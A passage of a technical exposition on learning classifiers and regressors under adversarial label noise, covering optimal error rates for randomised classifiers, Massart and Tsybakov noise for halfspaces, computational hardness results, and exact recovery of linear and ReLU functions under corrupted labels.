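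The attack needs β(x₀) = 1/2. This keeps the average at 0.1, but a cap below one half rules the attack out. With a cap of 0.49, the adversary can still corrupt 9.8% of all labels, only a fiftieth less than before, but at least 51% of the labels at x₀ are true in the long run. A majority vote over about 19,600 labels at x₀ picks the wrong label with probability at most 0.02. Since x₀ is a fifth of the data, collecting that many takes about 98,000 examples. The cap therefore lowers the unavoidable error from 0.1 to zero.

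For deterministic classifiers, 2η is also an upper bound on the lowest achievable error. A rule that is wrong on more than 2η of inputs fits the labels worse than the target does, so the best-fitting rule has a clean error of at most 2η, plus a sampling error that vanishes with more data.

### What the coin buys

A classifier that flips a coin for each prediction at x₀ always has an error of 0.1. A learner that instead flips one coin to fix its classifier's prediction at x₀ as positive or negative has the same expected error, but half the time it ends up with a classifier whose error is 0.2.

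The learner needs the coin because x₀ is so common. Suppose the disputed 20% consists of 10,000 equally rare inputs instead. The learner can flip a coin for each input in advance and record the results as its answers, which makes the classifier deterministic. About 5,000 of the 10,000 answers are wrong, give or take 50, so its error averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.001. Blanc proves that this conversion works for any randomised classifier, with extra error of order √(p·ln(1/δ)), where p is the probability of the most common input.

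For some classes the learner doesn't need this trick. For example, if the inputs follow a bell curve that is the same in every direction, two halfspaces whose boundaries pass through the centre at an angle of 36 degrees disagree on 20% of inputs. The adversary can turn the labels there into coin flips. The halfspace midway between them is 18 degrees from each, so its error is 0.1 whichever of the two is the target. But both original halfspaces fit the data equally well, so a learner that only looks for the best fit may return the wrong one.

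### The optimal errors

In April 2026, Blanc determined the lowest error that randomised classifiers can guarantee under the main adversarial models. The table lists these values beside those for deterministic classifiers, which have been known since the 1990s and early 2000s. With enough data, a learner can get arbitrarily close to each value.

| Adversary | Deterministic | Randomised | Both at η = 0.1 |
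|---|---|---|---|
| β(x) at most η < 1/2 at every input | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Worst-case label noise, either form | 2η | η | 0.2 and 0.1 |
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | η/(2(1 − η)) | 0.111 and 0.056 |
| Nasty noise, input distribution unknown | 2η | 3η/2 | 0.2 and 0.15 |
| Nasty noise, input distribution known | 2η | η | 0.2 and 0.1 |

Malicious noise permits a lower error than worst-case label noise, even though it can change inputs as well as labels. A malicious adversary has to add a false copy for every genuine example it cancels, so it can make both labels of x₀ equally likely only if x₀ has a probability of at most η/(1 − η), or 0.111. Under worst-case label noise, each change removes a true label and adds a false one, so the adversary can do the same to an input nearly twice as common.

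Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found the lower bound for randomised classifiers under malicious noise in 1999. According to Blanc, they could match this bound only with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs. With a sample of reasonable size, their error was 6/7 of the deterministic value, or 0.095 at η = 0.1, compared with the 0.056 now known to be achievable.

The value 3η/2 for nasty noise was a surprise, since the best earlier bounds were η from below and 2η from above. Blanc's lower bound uses about 1,000 ordinary inputs that share 80% of the distribution, plus two special inputs with a probability of about 10% each. The adversary replaces nearly all examples of one special input with false copies of the other. It leaves just enough examples of the first, with the wrong label, to make that input as rare as an ordinary one.

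The training data now contains one input that makes up 20% of the examples, with evenly split labels, and about 1,000 rare inputs whose labels look reliable. One of the rare inputs has a false label, but nothing in the data identifies it. If the learner accepts all the rare inputs' labels, it misclassifies an input whose true probability is 10%. It also has to guess at random on the input with evenly split labels, whose true probability is also 10%, so its total error is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. Guessing at random on all the rare inputs would be much worse, because nearly all their labels are true.

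A learner that knows the input distribution would notice that an input which should make up 10% of the data is almost absent. It can flip a coin to label that input too, which lowers the error to 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1.

Blanc and colleagues showed that malicious and nasty noise are nearly equivalent for learners that work for every input distribution. They converted any such learner with error τ under malicious noise into one with error of about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise, and asked whether the added error could be smaller. It cannot. At η = 0.1, the optimal τ is 0.056, so the conversion gives 0.056 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.15, which equals 3η/2, the lowest possible error under nasty noise.

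### How one classifier can suit every candidate

The learner doesn't know which rule is the target, so Blanc looks for a single classifier that does well enough whichever it is. For worst-case label noise, "well enough" means that, for every candidate rule c in the class:

P(h(x) ≠ c(x)) ≤ P(y ≠ c(x))

The condition requires the classifier to disagree with each candidate target no more often than the observed labels do. The observed labels disagree with the true target on at most a share η of inputs, so a classifier that meets the condition has a clean error of at most η. It may disagree often with a candidate that contradicts most of the labels, but such a candidate can't be the true target.

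We can show that such a classifier exists by considering a game in which the learner picks h and an opponent picks c to try to make the left side exceed the right. If the learner has a good reply to every probability distribution over candidates, then by von Neumann's minimax theorem it also has a randomised choice of h that works against every c. Finding a good reply to each distribution is much easier than finding that randomised choice directly, because the learner sees the opponent's distribution before replying.

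The reply is a majority vote. Suppose that candidates with 70% of the probability label an input positive. The vote is then positive and disagrees with the other 30%. The observed label disagrees with 30% if it is positive and with 70% if it is negative. The vote therefore disagrees with the candidates no more than the observed label does, both at every input and on average.

This argument produces a classifier that is a random mixture of majority votes. A mixture of the candidates themselves isn't always good enough. For example, suppose there are ten equally common inputs, and each of ten candidates marks a different one as positive. At η = 0.1, the adversary can flip the target's one positive label, so that all labels are negative. A mixture of the ten candidates must give some candidate a weight of 0.1 or less. If that candidate is the target, the others are each wrong on two of the ten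 inputs, so the mixture's error is at least 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A majority vote among any three different candidates is negative everywhere and has an error of 0.1.

The condition on h can be rearranged into what researchers on algorithmic fairness call multiaccuracy. It requires the gap between the labels and the average predictions to be uncorrelated with every rule in the class. If the class includes rules that pick out particular groups of people, the average prediction for each group must match its average label. Existing methods for building multiaccurate predictors therefore also produce learners with optimal error under agnostic noise.

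Malicious noise requires a different condition, because only the genuine examples count towards the error and the learner doesn't know which those are. No algorithm can be optimal for both kinds of noise. Suppose 20% of the data are copies of x₀ with a positive label and 10% are copies with a negative label. Under worst-case label noise with η = 0.2, the true label could be negative, so the classifier must predict positive at most two thirds of the time to keep the error to 0.2. Under malicious noise with η = 0.1, the negative examples could all be fake, so it must predict positive at least three quarters of the time to reach the optimum. Blanc's algorithm for malicious noise still reaches 3η/2 under worst-case label noise, which is lower than any deterministic algorithm can guarantee.

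When the adversary may change inputs and the learner knows their distribution D, the learner can use both kinds of evidence against a candidate. For any candidate c and any set F of inputs, the adversary must have replaced at least this share of a large sample:

(share of examples that contradict c or lie in F) − (probability of F under D)

In a clean sample labelled by c, this difference is about zero because every label matches c. Each replaced example can raise it by at most 1/n. Suppose an input that should make up 10% of the data makes up 20%, and a candidate also disagrees with the labels of 5% of the examples elsewhere. If that candidate is the target, at least 15% of the sample must be fake. Blanc proves that a single classifier can keep its error against every candidate below that candidate's largest such share, plus a small ε. For the true target, this share is about η.

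### From existence to algorithms

The only computationally demanding operation in many of these learners is finding the rule in the class that disagrees least with a given set of labelled examples. Given a solver for this task, Blanc's algorithm for malicious noise calls it on the order of 1/ε times, and the one for worst-case label noise calls it about 1/ε² times. Each call finds the candidate on which the current classifier does worst, and that candidate then gets more weight in the vote. The exception is nasty noise with a known input distribution, where Blanc's method searches through mixtures of votes by brute force.

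Klivans and colleagues closed this gap in September 2026. Their algorithm reaches an error of η + ε with a polynomial number of calls to the solver, given a clean sample of unlabelled inputs. In each round, it takes a majority vote over its current weighting of the candidates, then uses the solver to find a candidate to add. The final classifier picks one of these votes at random for each prediction. Blanc's argument shows that no vote does badly on average against the weighting that produced it. A standard result on repeated decisions then implies that, over many rounds, no single candidate does much better against the votes than those weightings did. This holds for the true target, even though the algorithm never identifies it.

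The guarantee is far from practical as stated. It requires (300/ε)⁴ rounds, or about 8 × 10¹⁷ for ε = 0.01, and the solver must handle a problem that is NP-hard even for halfspaces.

Klivans and colleagues avoid the solver for classes whose rules low-degree polynomials can approximate, when the inputs follow a suitable distribution such as a bell curve. Their algorithm adjusts the coefficients of a polynomial instead of working with candidate rules. A few planted inputs could make a polynomial's values enormous, so in each round the algorithm discards examples that make certain polynomial averages larger than the clean inputs allow. Apart from a small initial loss, this filtering removes at least as many corrupted examples as clean ones.

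For halfspaces with Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, the running time is d raised to a power of about 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in d for a fixed ε, but at ε = 0.1 the exponent is on the order of 100. Earlier efficient algorithms guaranteed an error of at best 2η + ε even in this case, so at η = 0.1 the guarantee drops from just over 0.2 to just over 0.1. Since every single input has probability zero under a Gaussian distribution, the learner can fix the coin flips in advance and use a deterministic classifier.

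For Gaussian inputs and uniformly random bits, Klivans and colleagues also show that a weaker kind of polynomial approximation is enough for learning when the adversary replaces inputs as well as labels. Efficient algorithms for agnostic noise rely on the same kind. This approximation is known to be necessary for learning under agnostic noise in the statistical query model, where a learner sees only estimated averages and not individual examples. For natural classes in that model, efficient learning when the adversary corrupts only labels therefore implies efficient learning when it also replaces inputs. The running time is longer, because if agnostic learning takes polynomials of degree ℓ, their general method needs a degree of order ℓ²/ε⁴.

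## Massart noise: the computational cost of an unknown attack probability

If β(x) stays below one half at every input, enough data determine the target, but finding it can take far too long. Under Massart noise, the learner knows the cap η on the attack probability but not its value at each input. For halfspaces, the error guarantee of the best efficient algorithms depends on η, even when almost every label is correct.

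### From malicious misclassification to Massart noise

Robert Sloan defined the model in 1988 under the name malicious misclassification noise, and developed it with Ronald Rivest in the 1990s. In Sloan's version, the adversary controls each label with probability η and may leave it correct. Massart and Nédélec (2006) instead required that, for every x, the label be wrong with probability at most η. Vladimir Vapnik had studied a very similar condition in 1982.

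The two versions allow the same flip rates, since Sloan's adversary can decline some of its chances to flip a label. From here on, β(x) is the resulting flip rate at x, as if the adversary used every chance it had.

Diochnos distinguishes the two versions because Sloan's adversary may also react to earlier examples. With η = 0.4 and 1,000 labels, the adversary could toss one fair coin at the start to decide whether to flip every label it gets the chance to flip or none. The sample would then have either about 400 false labels or none, whereas independent flips at a rate of 0.2 would give about 200. Each label is wrong with probability 0.2 in both cases, but the examples are independent, as most proofs assume, only when the flips are independent.

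Sloan asked in 1988 whether an efficient algorithm could learn disjunctions under this noise. A disjunction is a simple kind of halfspace, such as "spam if the message contains any of these words". Edith Cohen asked the same about all halfspaces in 1997. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) reports that no efficient algorithm before its own was known to achieve even 49% error on disjunctions with η = 1%.

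### Why fewer false labels can make learning harder

If every label flips with the same probability η, the average label at x is (1 − 2η)·f*(x), with labels written as +1 and −1. For any function g of the input, it follows that:

average of g(x)·y = (1 − 2η) · average of g(x)·f*(x)

A learner who knows η can divide the noisy average by 1 − 2η to recover the clean one. Any algorithm that uses the data only through such averages can therefore tolerate uniform noise. Under Massart noise, the factor 1 − 2β(x) varies with the input, so dividing by a single number does not recover the clean average.

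For example, suppose that every true label is +1, and that g is 1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. The clean average of g(x)·y is 0, and flipping all labels at a rate of 0.4 leaves it at 0. Now suppose the adversary flips labels at a rate of 0.4 only where g is 1, which halves the number of false labels. The observed average becomes 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.4. Dividing by 0.2 to correct for uniform flipping gives −2, which is impossible for an average of numbers that are all 1 or −1.

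Minimising a convex surrogate, another standard method, also fails under Massart noise. The number of mistakes jumps as w changes, which makes it hard to minimise, so many learners instead minimise a bowl-shaped function of w that penalises mistakes and whose local minima are all global. Let the inputs have length at most 1, and let the margin γ be the smallest distance from any input to the true boundary. Under uniform noise with γ > 0, minimising one suitable surrogate is enough to learn the halfspace.

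Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that every convex loss that decreases as predictions improve fails on some distribution with Massart noise, where its minimiser has an observed error of at least η/(8γ) or one half, whichever is smaller. At η = 0.1 and a margin of γ = 0.025, this bound is one half, which is no better than guessing.

### The 2019 algorithm

Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos still use a convex surrogate, but they trust its minimiser only on some of the inputs. Their loss charges (1 − λ)·|w·x| for a prediction that disagrees with the label and gives back λ·|w·x| for one that agrees, where λ is slightly above η. Averaged over the possible labels of x, this is:

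loss at x = (observed error at x − λ) · |w·x|

Without the factor |w·x|, the average loss would be the observed error minus a constant, and minimising it would solve the problem. The factor makes the loss convex, but it also gives little weight to mistakes near the boundary.

An example with two inputs shows the effect. Let η = 0.2 and set λ to 0.2 as well, for simplicity.

| Input | Share of data | True label | β(x) |
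|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 80% | +1 | 0.1 |
| B = (0.1, −0.1) | 20% | −1 | 0 |

The halfspace with weight vector (1, 2) labels both inputs correctly. But among vectors of length 1, the surrogate is smallest at about w = (0.97, 0.24), which labels both inputs positive. Its observed error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 28%, well above the cap. The mistake on B adds little to the surrogate because B is only 0.07 from this boundary, while A is 0.97 from it.

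The algorithm exploits that difference in distance:

1. Minimise the surrogate over the inputs not yet handled, by adjusting w a little after each example.
2. Among regions of the form |w·x| ≥ T that aren't too small, find the one with the lowest observed error.
3. Fix the predictions in that region to the sign of w·x, and set the region aside.
4. Repeat on the remaining inputs until they make up less than a share ε of the total, then label those arbitrarily.

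In the example, a cut-off of T = 0.5 selects only A, where the observed error is 10%. The second round runs only on B and fits it perfectly. The total observed error is 8%, the same as that of the true halfspace.

A reliable region exists whenever the surrogate is negative. The factor |w·x| is the length of the range of cut-offs T for which x is in the region, so summing (observed error at x − λ) over the inputs in the region, and then over all cut-offs, gives the surrogate. If this total is negative, the sum for some cut-off must be negative too, which means the observed error in that cut-off's region is below λ.

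The surrogate loss is negative at the true weight vector w*, because the loss at each x is (β(x) − λ)·|w*·x| and β(x) ≤ η < λ. The minimiser's loss is at least as low, so it is also negative. The same argument works in each new round because the bound on β(x) holds at every input, including those that remain. Under worst-case noise, the remaining inputs could be exactly those whose labels the adversary has falsified.

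With a margin γ, each round handles at least about a γε fraction of the remaining inputs, so the algorithm needs at most on the order of log(1/ε)/(γε) rounds. Without a margin, the algorithm first discards outliers and rescales the rest, so that inputs lie far enough from the true boundary on average. It runs in time polynomial in the dimension, 1/ε and the number of bits that describe an input, and guarantees an observed error of at most η + ε for any input distribution. The resulting classifier is a list of halfspaces with cut-offs, but a 2020 algorithm achieves the same error with a single halfspace.

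### The maximum against the average

No classifier can have a lower observed error than the target, whose observed error is the average of β(x). If β(x) equals the cap η everywhere, so does its average, and no algorithm can improve on the 2019 guarantee by more than ε.

Suppose instead that β(x) = 0.4 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. The target's observed error is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.4%, but the guarantee only bounds the classifier's observed error at 40%, a hundred times as much. The classifier's clean error could therefore be as high as 40.4%, although a learner with unlimited computing time could reduce it to almost zero.

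Diakonikolas and colleagues show that, with a margin, their algorithm has error slightly below η if the average attack probability is below that cap. With a margin of γ = 0.1, their bound for this case improves by only about 0.01 percentage points. The classifier's actual error may be much lower than the bound, as in the example with A and B, but this isn't guaranteed for every distribution.

In low dimensions, a learner can close the gap by looking for a sample without false labels. Suppose it uses 50 examples per dimension. In 10 dimensions, the probability that all 500 labels are true is 0.996⁵⁰⁰, or about 13%. The learner can draw several samples, fit a halfspace to each one that a halfspace can separate perfectly, and test these halfspaces on fresh data. In 10,000 dimensions, the probability that all 500,000 labels are true is about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰. The method is efficient only if the average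 of β(x) is at most one over the dimension, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Evidence that the gap is real

The first lower bounds concern statistical query algorithms, which use only estimated averages over the data. Almost all known learning algorithms can work this way, apart from those that solve exact systems of equations, as Diakonikolas and Kane (2021) note in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*. They prove that no efficient statistical query algorithm can guarantee an error below some constant multiple of η, even when the average of β(x) is close to one over the dimension.

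*Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Nasser and Tiegel, 2022) raised the bound to η, which matches the 2019 algorithm. The result holds even if β(x) is always 0 or η and equals η on only a vanishing share of inputs. The case with β(x) = 0.4 on 1% of inputs has this form.

At η = 0.4, the construction makes 60% of the labels positive and 40% negative. Along one hidden direction, the positive and negative examples occupy separate intervals, except for small overlaps where 60% of the examples are positive. In all other directions, the inputs follow the same bell curve for both labels. If the target is positive in the overlaps, the labels there have a flip rate of exactly 0.4. If the overlaps contain 1% of inputs, the target's observed error is 0.4%.

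A learner who doesn't find the hidden direction can do no better than label every example positive, with an error of 40%. Finding the direction from averages is hard because, along it, the positive and negative examples each have nearly the same mean, variance and higher moments as a bell curve.

A target with several intervals isn't a halfspace in the original coordinates, but a polynomial inequality can describe it. That inequality becomes linear when each product of coordinates is treated as a separate coordinate. For example, x² − 3x + 2 > 0 is a linear condition on the pair (x, x²). The hard problem is therefore about halfspaces in a higher dimension.

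These proofs need no unproved assumption, but they cover only statistical query algorithms. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) extended the hardness result to all polynomial-time algorithms by assuming that the "learning with errors" problem is hard. The problem is to distinguish random numbers from noisy products with a secret vector, computed modulo some whole number. Much of modern cryptography relies on its difficulty. The paper assumes that no algorithm solves it in time 2^(n^c) for any constant c below 1, where n is the length of the secret vector.

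The proof turns learning-with-errors data into labelled examples. If there is a secret vector, the labels follow a halfspace with Massart noise; otherwise they are almost independent of the inputs. A learner with low enough error would fit the labels only in the first case, so it would reveal whether a secret exists. Under the hardness assumption, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error below some constant multiple of η, whatever kind of classifier it returns. This result doesn't rule out a constant-factor improvement in the error, which the statistical query bound does rule out for its narrower class of algorithms.

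Worst-case noise is harder still. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a result by Amit Daniely that efficient statistical query algorithms can barely beat random guessing under such noise, even if the best halfspace has almost no observed error. The table compares three adversaries that each corrupt 0.4% of labels on average, in high dimensions and with no assumptions about the inputs.

| Noise | Observed error of the target | What efficient algorithms can guarantee |
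|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips at a rate of 0.004 | 0.4% | About 0.4% |
| Massart noise with a cap of 0.4 | 0.4% | About 40% |
| Worst-case label noise | 0.4% | About 50% |

Collecting more data or choosing a better surrogate therefore won't close the gap for every distribution. The learner needs to assume something about the inputs or about β(x).

### What bell-curve inputs buy

The structure of the hard distributions is hidden in a carefully built pattern of inputs. If the inputs follow a bell curve that is the same in every direction, no such pattern exists, and efficient algorithms can come within ε of the target's observed error. In the case with β(x) = 0.4 on 1% of inputs, they can reach an error of about 0.4% instead of 40%.

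The first result of this kind, in 2015, assumed inputs spread evenly over a sphere and required η to be below about one in a million. According to *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution*, later algorithms work for every η below one half and for a broader class of distributions. Their running time is polynomial in the dimension d, in 1/ε and in 1/(1 − 2η) if the boundary passes through the centre.

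The problem is harder when the boundary is away from the centre. The guarantee doesn't cover the usual trick of adding a coordinate that always equals 1 to turn the threshold into an ordinary weight, because the inputs then no longer follow a bell curve in every direction. The paper gives an algorithm for general boundaries that runs in time d^(O(log(1/p))) times a polynomial in 1/ε, where p is the share of inputs with the rarer true label. It also proves that statistical query algorithms can't do substantially better.

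The simplest average that could reveal the boundary's direction shows why the boundary's distance from the centre matters. Let z be an input's position along the direction perpendicular to the boundary, in standard deviations from the centre, and let y be its label. If the boundary passes through the centre, the average of z·y is 0.80 with true labels, and an adversary with cap η can reduce it to no less than (1 − 2η) × 0.80.

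If the boundary is at z = 3, the average of z times the true label is only 0.0089. The adversary can cancel it by flipping about 1.1% of the labels at negative z. The learner then has to use averages of the label times products of several coordinates. There are about d^k products of k coordinates, and the adversary can cancel the averages for larger k as the boundary moves outwards.

This attack places false labels far from the boundary and leaves the labels near it correct. Mazumdar and colleagues rule it out by assuming that the flip rate falls with distance from the boundary in a regular way. Under this assumption, their 2026 algorithm runs in polynomial time and needs on the order of d/p examples to find the direction. With d = 100 and the boundary at z = 3, that is about 74,000 examples, ignoring constants.

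A learner may not know whether its inputs follow a bell curve or whether the noise stays within the cap. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* gives an algorithm that either returns a classifier with a certificate that its observed error is nearly optimal, or rejects the data. The algorithm rarely rejects data that satisfy these assumptions.

To check a candidate halfspace h, the algorithm cuts the input space into thin slices parallel to h's boundary. It tests whether each slice contains the right share of inputs and whether those inputs have the right low-order moments. It then checks the labels. If h is the target and the noise respects the cap, the average of h(x)·y is at least 1 − 2η at every input, so the average under any nonnegative weighting of the inputs is too. The algorithm tests this for weightings given by squares of low-degree polynomials. If a better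 halfspace existed, some of these weightings would concentrate on the region where it disagrees with h, and the weighted average would fall below 1 − 2η.

The running time is d raised to an exponent that grows with a power of log(1/ε) and with 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 25 at η = 0.4 and 2,500 at η = 0.49. For statistical query algorithms, the paper proves that the exponent must grow about this fast with 1/(1 − 2η)², even when the boundary is close to the centre. Learners that don't have to certify their answer avoid this growth.

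### What a margin buys

A margin reduces the number of examples needed but leaves the error guarantee at η + ε, as in every row of the table except the last. The last row allows unlimited computing time and achieves an error equal to the average of β(x) plus ε. The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Examples needed | With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 algorithm | 1/(γ³ε⁵) | 10¹³ |
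| 2020 algorithm | 1/(γ⁴ε³) | 10¹⁰ |
| 2025 algorithms | 1/(γ²ε²) | 10⁶ |
| Unlimited computing time | 1/(γ²ε) | 10⁴ |

*A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis, 2025) and *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* independently reached the bound in the third row in January 2025. The same number of examples was already the best known for uniform flips, so letting the adversary decline to flip a label no longer requires extra data. Lower bounds for statistical query algorithms indicate that the 1/ε² factor is necessary for efficient learning, even under uniform noise.

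The older algorithms estimate errors within regions that may contain only a small share of the inputs, so they discard most of their examples. The 2025 algorithms use all examples but give more weight to those near the current boundary. In the example with A and B, dividing each loss by |w·x| changes the surrogate at w = (0.97, 0.24) from −0.066 to 0.28 − 0.20 = 0.08. The positive value shows that the halfspace's error exceeds the cap.

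Using weights that change with w would make the surrogate non-convex again, so the algorithms take the weights from the previous step. They also limit the weights to about 1/γ, because an input can lie arbitrarily close to the current boundary even if it is far from the true one. The version in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, called Perspectron, updates w after each example as follows:

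new w = w + s · (y − (1 − 2η)·sign(w·x)) · x / (|w·x| + γ)

At η = 0.4, a label that agrees with the current prediction reinforces it with strength 0.8, and a label that disagrees pushes against it with strength 1.2. If the prediction at x is right and β(x) = 0.4, the two effects cancel on average, because 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.4 × 1.2. If β(x) is lower, the net effect supports the right prediction. If the prediction is wrong, at least 60% of the labels at x disagree with it, and the net push towards the correct label has a strength of at least 0.6 × 1.2 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.4. These strengths depend only on the cap η, so the rule can be applied without knowing β(x).

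A learner that knows more about β can do much better. The same paper considers a cap that depends on an input's distance from the true boundary and never rises as that distance grows. If the learner knows how the cap depends on distance, an efficient algorithm can bring the observed error down to the cap's average over the inputs, plus ε. Suppose the learner knows that flip rates can be as high as 0.4 within a certain distance of the boundary and are zero beyond it. If 1% of inputs lie within that distance, the guarantee falls from 40% to 0.4%. The algorithm needs about 1/(γ²ε⁴) examples, more than Perspectron does.

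### When β(x) may reach one half

Massart and Nédélec's original definition allows η = 1/2. This case is worth including because studies of human annotators show that people often guess when an item is too hard for them. No learner can recover the true label where β(x) = 1/2, so low clean error may be impossible to achieve. Low observed error is still a sensible goal, since every prediction at such an input disagrees with the observed label half the time.

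For Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* gives an algorithm that comes within ε of the target's observed error using d^(O(log(1/ε))) examples. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 roughly doubles the exponent. Statistical query algorithms can't avoid this growth, even if the halfspace's boundary passes through the origin. Nasser and Tiegel show that, without assumptions on the inputs, such algorithms can't efficiently beat random guessing, even if only a vanishing share of the labels are coin flips.

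Under Tsybakov noise, the parameter α limits how often β(x) comes close to one half. Values near 1 make high flip rates very rare, while values near 0 hardly restrict them. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, determined how quickly a learner with unlimited computing time can approach the target's observed error. Up to constants, and for a fixed probability of failure, the best possible excess error after n examples is:

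(V/n)^(1/(2 − α))

where V is the VC dimension. For halfspaces in ten dimensions and 100,000 examples, this is about 0.0023 at α = 1/2. The limits are 0.0001 as α approaches 1 and 0.01 as it approaches 0. The previous upper bound, from Massart and Nédélec, had an extra logarithmic factor that stood for twenty years. The new method removes it by dividing the inputs into regions with different noise levels and requiring a suitable error in each.

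Computation is again the obstacle for halfspaces with arbitrary inputs. A cap just below one half on very few inputs satisfies both the Massart and the Tsybakov conditions, so Nasser and Tiegel's lower bound also applies to Tsybakov noise. For example, with α = 1/2 and a suitable constant, Tsybakov noise allows β(x) = 0.49 on 1% of inputs and 0 elsewhere. The target's observed error is then 0.49%, but the 2019 algorithm guarantees only an error of about 49%.

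## Numerical labels replaced by arbitrary values

For halfspaces, a cap below one half on β(x) determines the target, but finding it can be computationally hard. With numerical labels, an efficient algorithm can recover w* exactly under the same cap, given mild conditions on the inputs, even if the adversary may write any number when the coin flip allows a change. A true numerical label w*·x gives an exact equation for w*, whereas a true yes-or-no label shows only which side of the boundary an input lies on. As a result, d true numerical labels on independent inputs determine all d weights. The difficulty is that the learner doesn't know which labels are true.

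### From the median to absolute errors

The median of repeated labels recovers f(x) when fewer than half of them are false. It also minimizes the total absolute error. Suppose five true labels are 2 and four false ones are 1,000,000. Moving the estimate from 2 to 3 adds 1 to the error on each true label and subtracts 1 from the error on each false one, so the total rises by 1.

The same comparison works for linear regression, where one weight vector has to fit many different inputs. Let L(w) be the average of |y − w·x|, and compare w* with another vector w* + r. If the coin at x doesn't permit an attack, the label is true, and the error there rises from 0 to |r·x|. If the coin permits one, the error can fall by at most |r·x|, whatever number the adversary wrote. Therefore:

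L(w* + r) − L(w*) ≥ E[(1 − β(x))·|r·x|] − E[β(x)·|r·x|] = E|r·x| − 2·E[β(x)·|r·x|]

With unlimited data, minimising the absolute error thus finds w* if, for every nonzero vector r:

E[β(x)·|r·x|] < ½ · E|r·x|

If the left side is larger than the right for some r, the method can fail. The adversary sets every label it can corrupt to (w* + r)·x, which gives w* + r a lower absolute error than w*.

If β(x) is capped below one half at every input, the condition holds unless all the inputs lie on one hyperplane through the origin. The condition can also hold when β(x) exceeds one half on some inputs. For example, suppose x is a single number, uniform between −2 and 2, so that E|x| = 1. If β(x) = 1 on the inputs nearest zero and 0 elsewhere, the adversary can control up to 70.7% of all labels before the method fails. If β(x) = 1 on the inputs farthest from zero instead, the limit is 29.3%.

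With more than one weight, a much smaller average attack probability can be too high. Suppose 90% of inputs are (1, 0) and 10% are (0, 1), and the attack probability β is 0 for (1, 0) and 0.6 for (0, 1). The average is 0.06, but only (0, 1) carries information about the second weight, and most of its labels can be false.

The condition describes how much corruption this method can withstand, and a slower method can sometimes withstand more. If x is uniform between −2 and 2 and the farthest 40% of inputs are exposed, minimising absolute errors can fail. Searching for the line through the most points would still find w*, because 60% of the points lie on it, but that search is slow when x has many dimensions.

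### Exact recovery under any cap below one half

Diakonikolas, Park and Tzamos extended Massart noise to numerical labels in 2021. Each label is open to attack with probability η, in which case the adversary may replace it with any number or leave it alone. The 2021 algorithms return w* exactly with probability at least 9/10 for every η below one half, while Karmakar and colleagues' algorithm only approximates w*. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

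| Target | Condition on the inputs | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear function | No hyperplane through the origin contains more than a share 1 − ρ | d³/(ρ(1 − 2η)²) |
| ReLU unit | Every half-space bounded by such a hyperplane contains at least a share λ, and no hyperplane contains more than 1 − ρ of the inputs in it | d³/(ρλ²(1 − 2η)²) |

If the inputs are Gaussian and centred at the origin, ρ = 1 and λ = 1/2. With ten dimensions and η = 0.4, the formulas give 25,000 examples for a linear function and 100,000 for a ReLU unit. Neither number depends on a target accuracy ε, because the answer is exact. The running time is polynomial but depends on the number of bits used to represent the inputs and weights.

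Some condition of each kind is necessary. If all inputs lie on one hyperplane, the part of w* perpendicular to it has no effect on any label. If no input satisfies w·x > 0, the ReLU units with weights w and 2w both output zero on every input, so they cannot be distinguished even with clean data.

A learner might then settle for accurate predictions without identifying w*. For linear functions, Diakonikolas, Park and Tzamos give an efficient algorithm that predicts exactly right on all but an ε fraction of inputs, for any input distribution. They leave the ReLU case open and suspect that it is computationally hard.

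### How a few distant inputs can spoil the estimate

When β(x) = η everywhere, the directional condition always holds for the full distribution, but it can fail in a sample. Suppose w* = 1, and 999 of 1,000 inputs are 1 while the last is 10,000. With η = 0.1, there is a 10% chance that the adversary gets to corrupt the label of the distant input. If so, the adversary changes that label from 10,000 to 20,000 and leaves every other label true. A slope of 2 fits the false label exactly and is off by 1 on each of the other 999, for a total error of 999. The true slope is off by 10,000 on the false label alone, so the method returns a slope of 2.

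Collecting a larger number of distant inputs would help. With ten of them, the probability that at least five are open to attack is about 0.16%. But if one input in a thousand is distant, collecting ten takes about 10,000 examples, and it would take more if distant inputs were rarer.

Rescaling solves the problem without extra data. If a learner divides an input and its label by the same positive number, a true example stays true for both linear functions and ReLU units. Dividing by 10,000 turns the false example (10,000, 20,000) into (1, 2), which counts no more than any other example. The slope of 2 then has a total error of 999, while the true slope has a total error of 1.

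In several dimensions, giving every input length 1 isn't enough. Suppose 998 inputs are (1, 0.001) or (1, −0.001), in equal numbers, and two are (0, 1). All have length almost exactly 1. For the second weight, the 998 inputs contribute 0.998 to the sum of |r·x| and the other two contribute 2, so false labels on those two can outweigh true labels on the other 998.

The remedy is to multiply the second coordinate by 1,000 and then shorten every input to length 1 again. The 998 inputs become (0.71, 0.71) or (0.71, −0.71), and their total contribution to the second weight rises to about 706, compared with 2 for the others. The data are now close to radial isotropy, in which all inputs have length 1 and the average of (v·x)² is 1/d for every unit vector v.

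The algorithm for linear functions has three steps:

1. Compute a matrix A that brings the inputs close to radial isotropy when each x becomes Ax/‖Ax‖.
2. Divide each label by ‖Ax‖, and minimise the total absolute error on the new data by linear programming.
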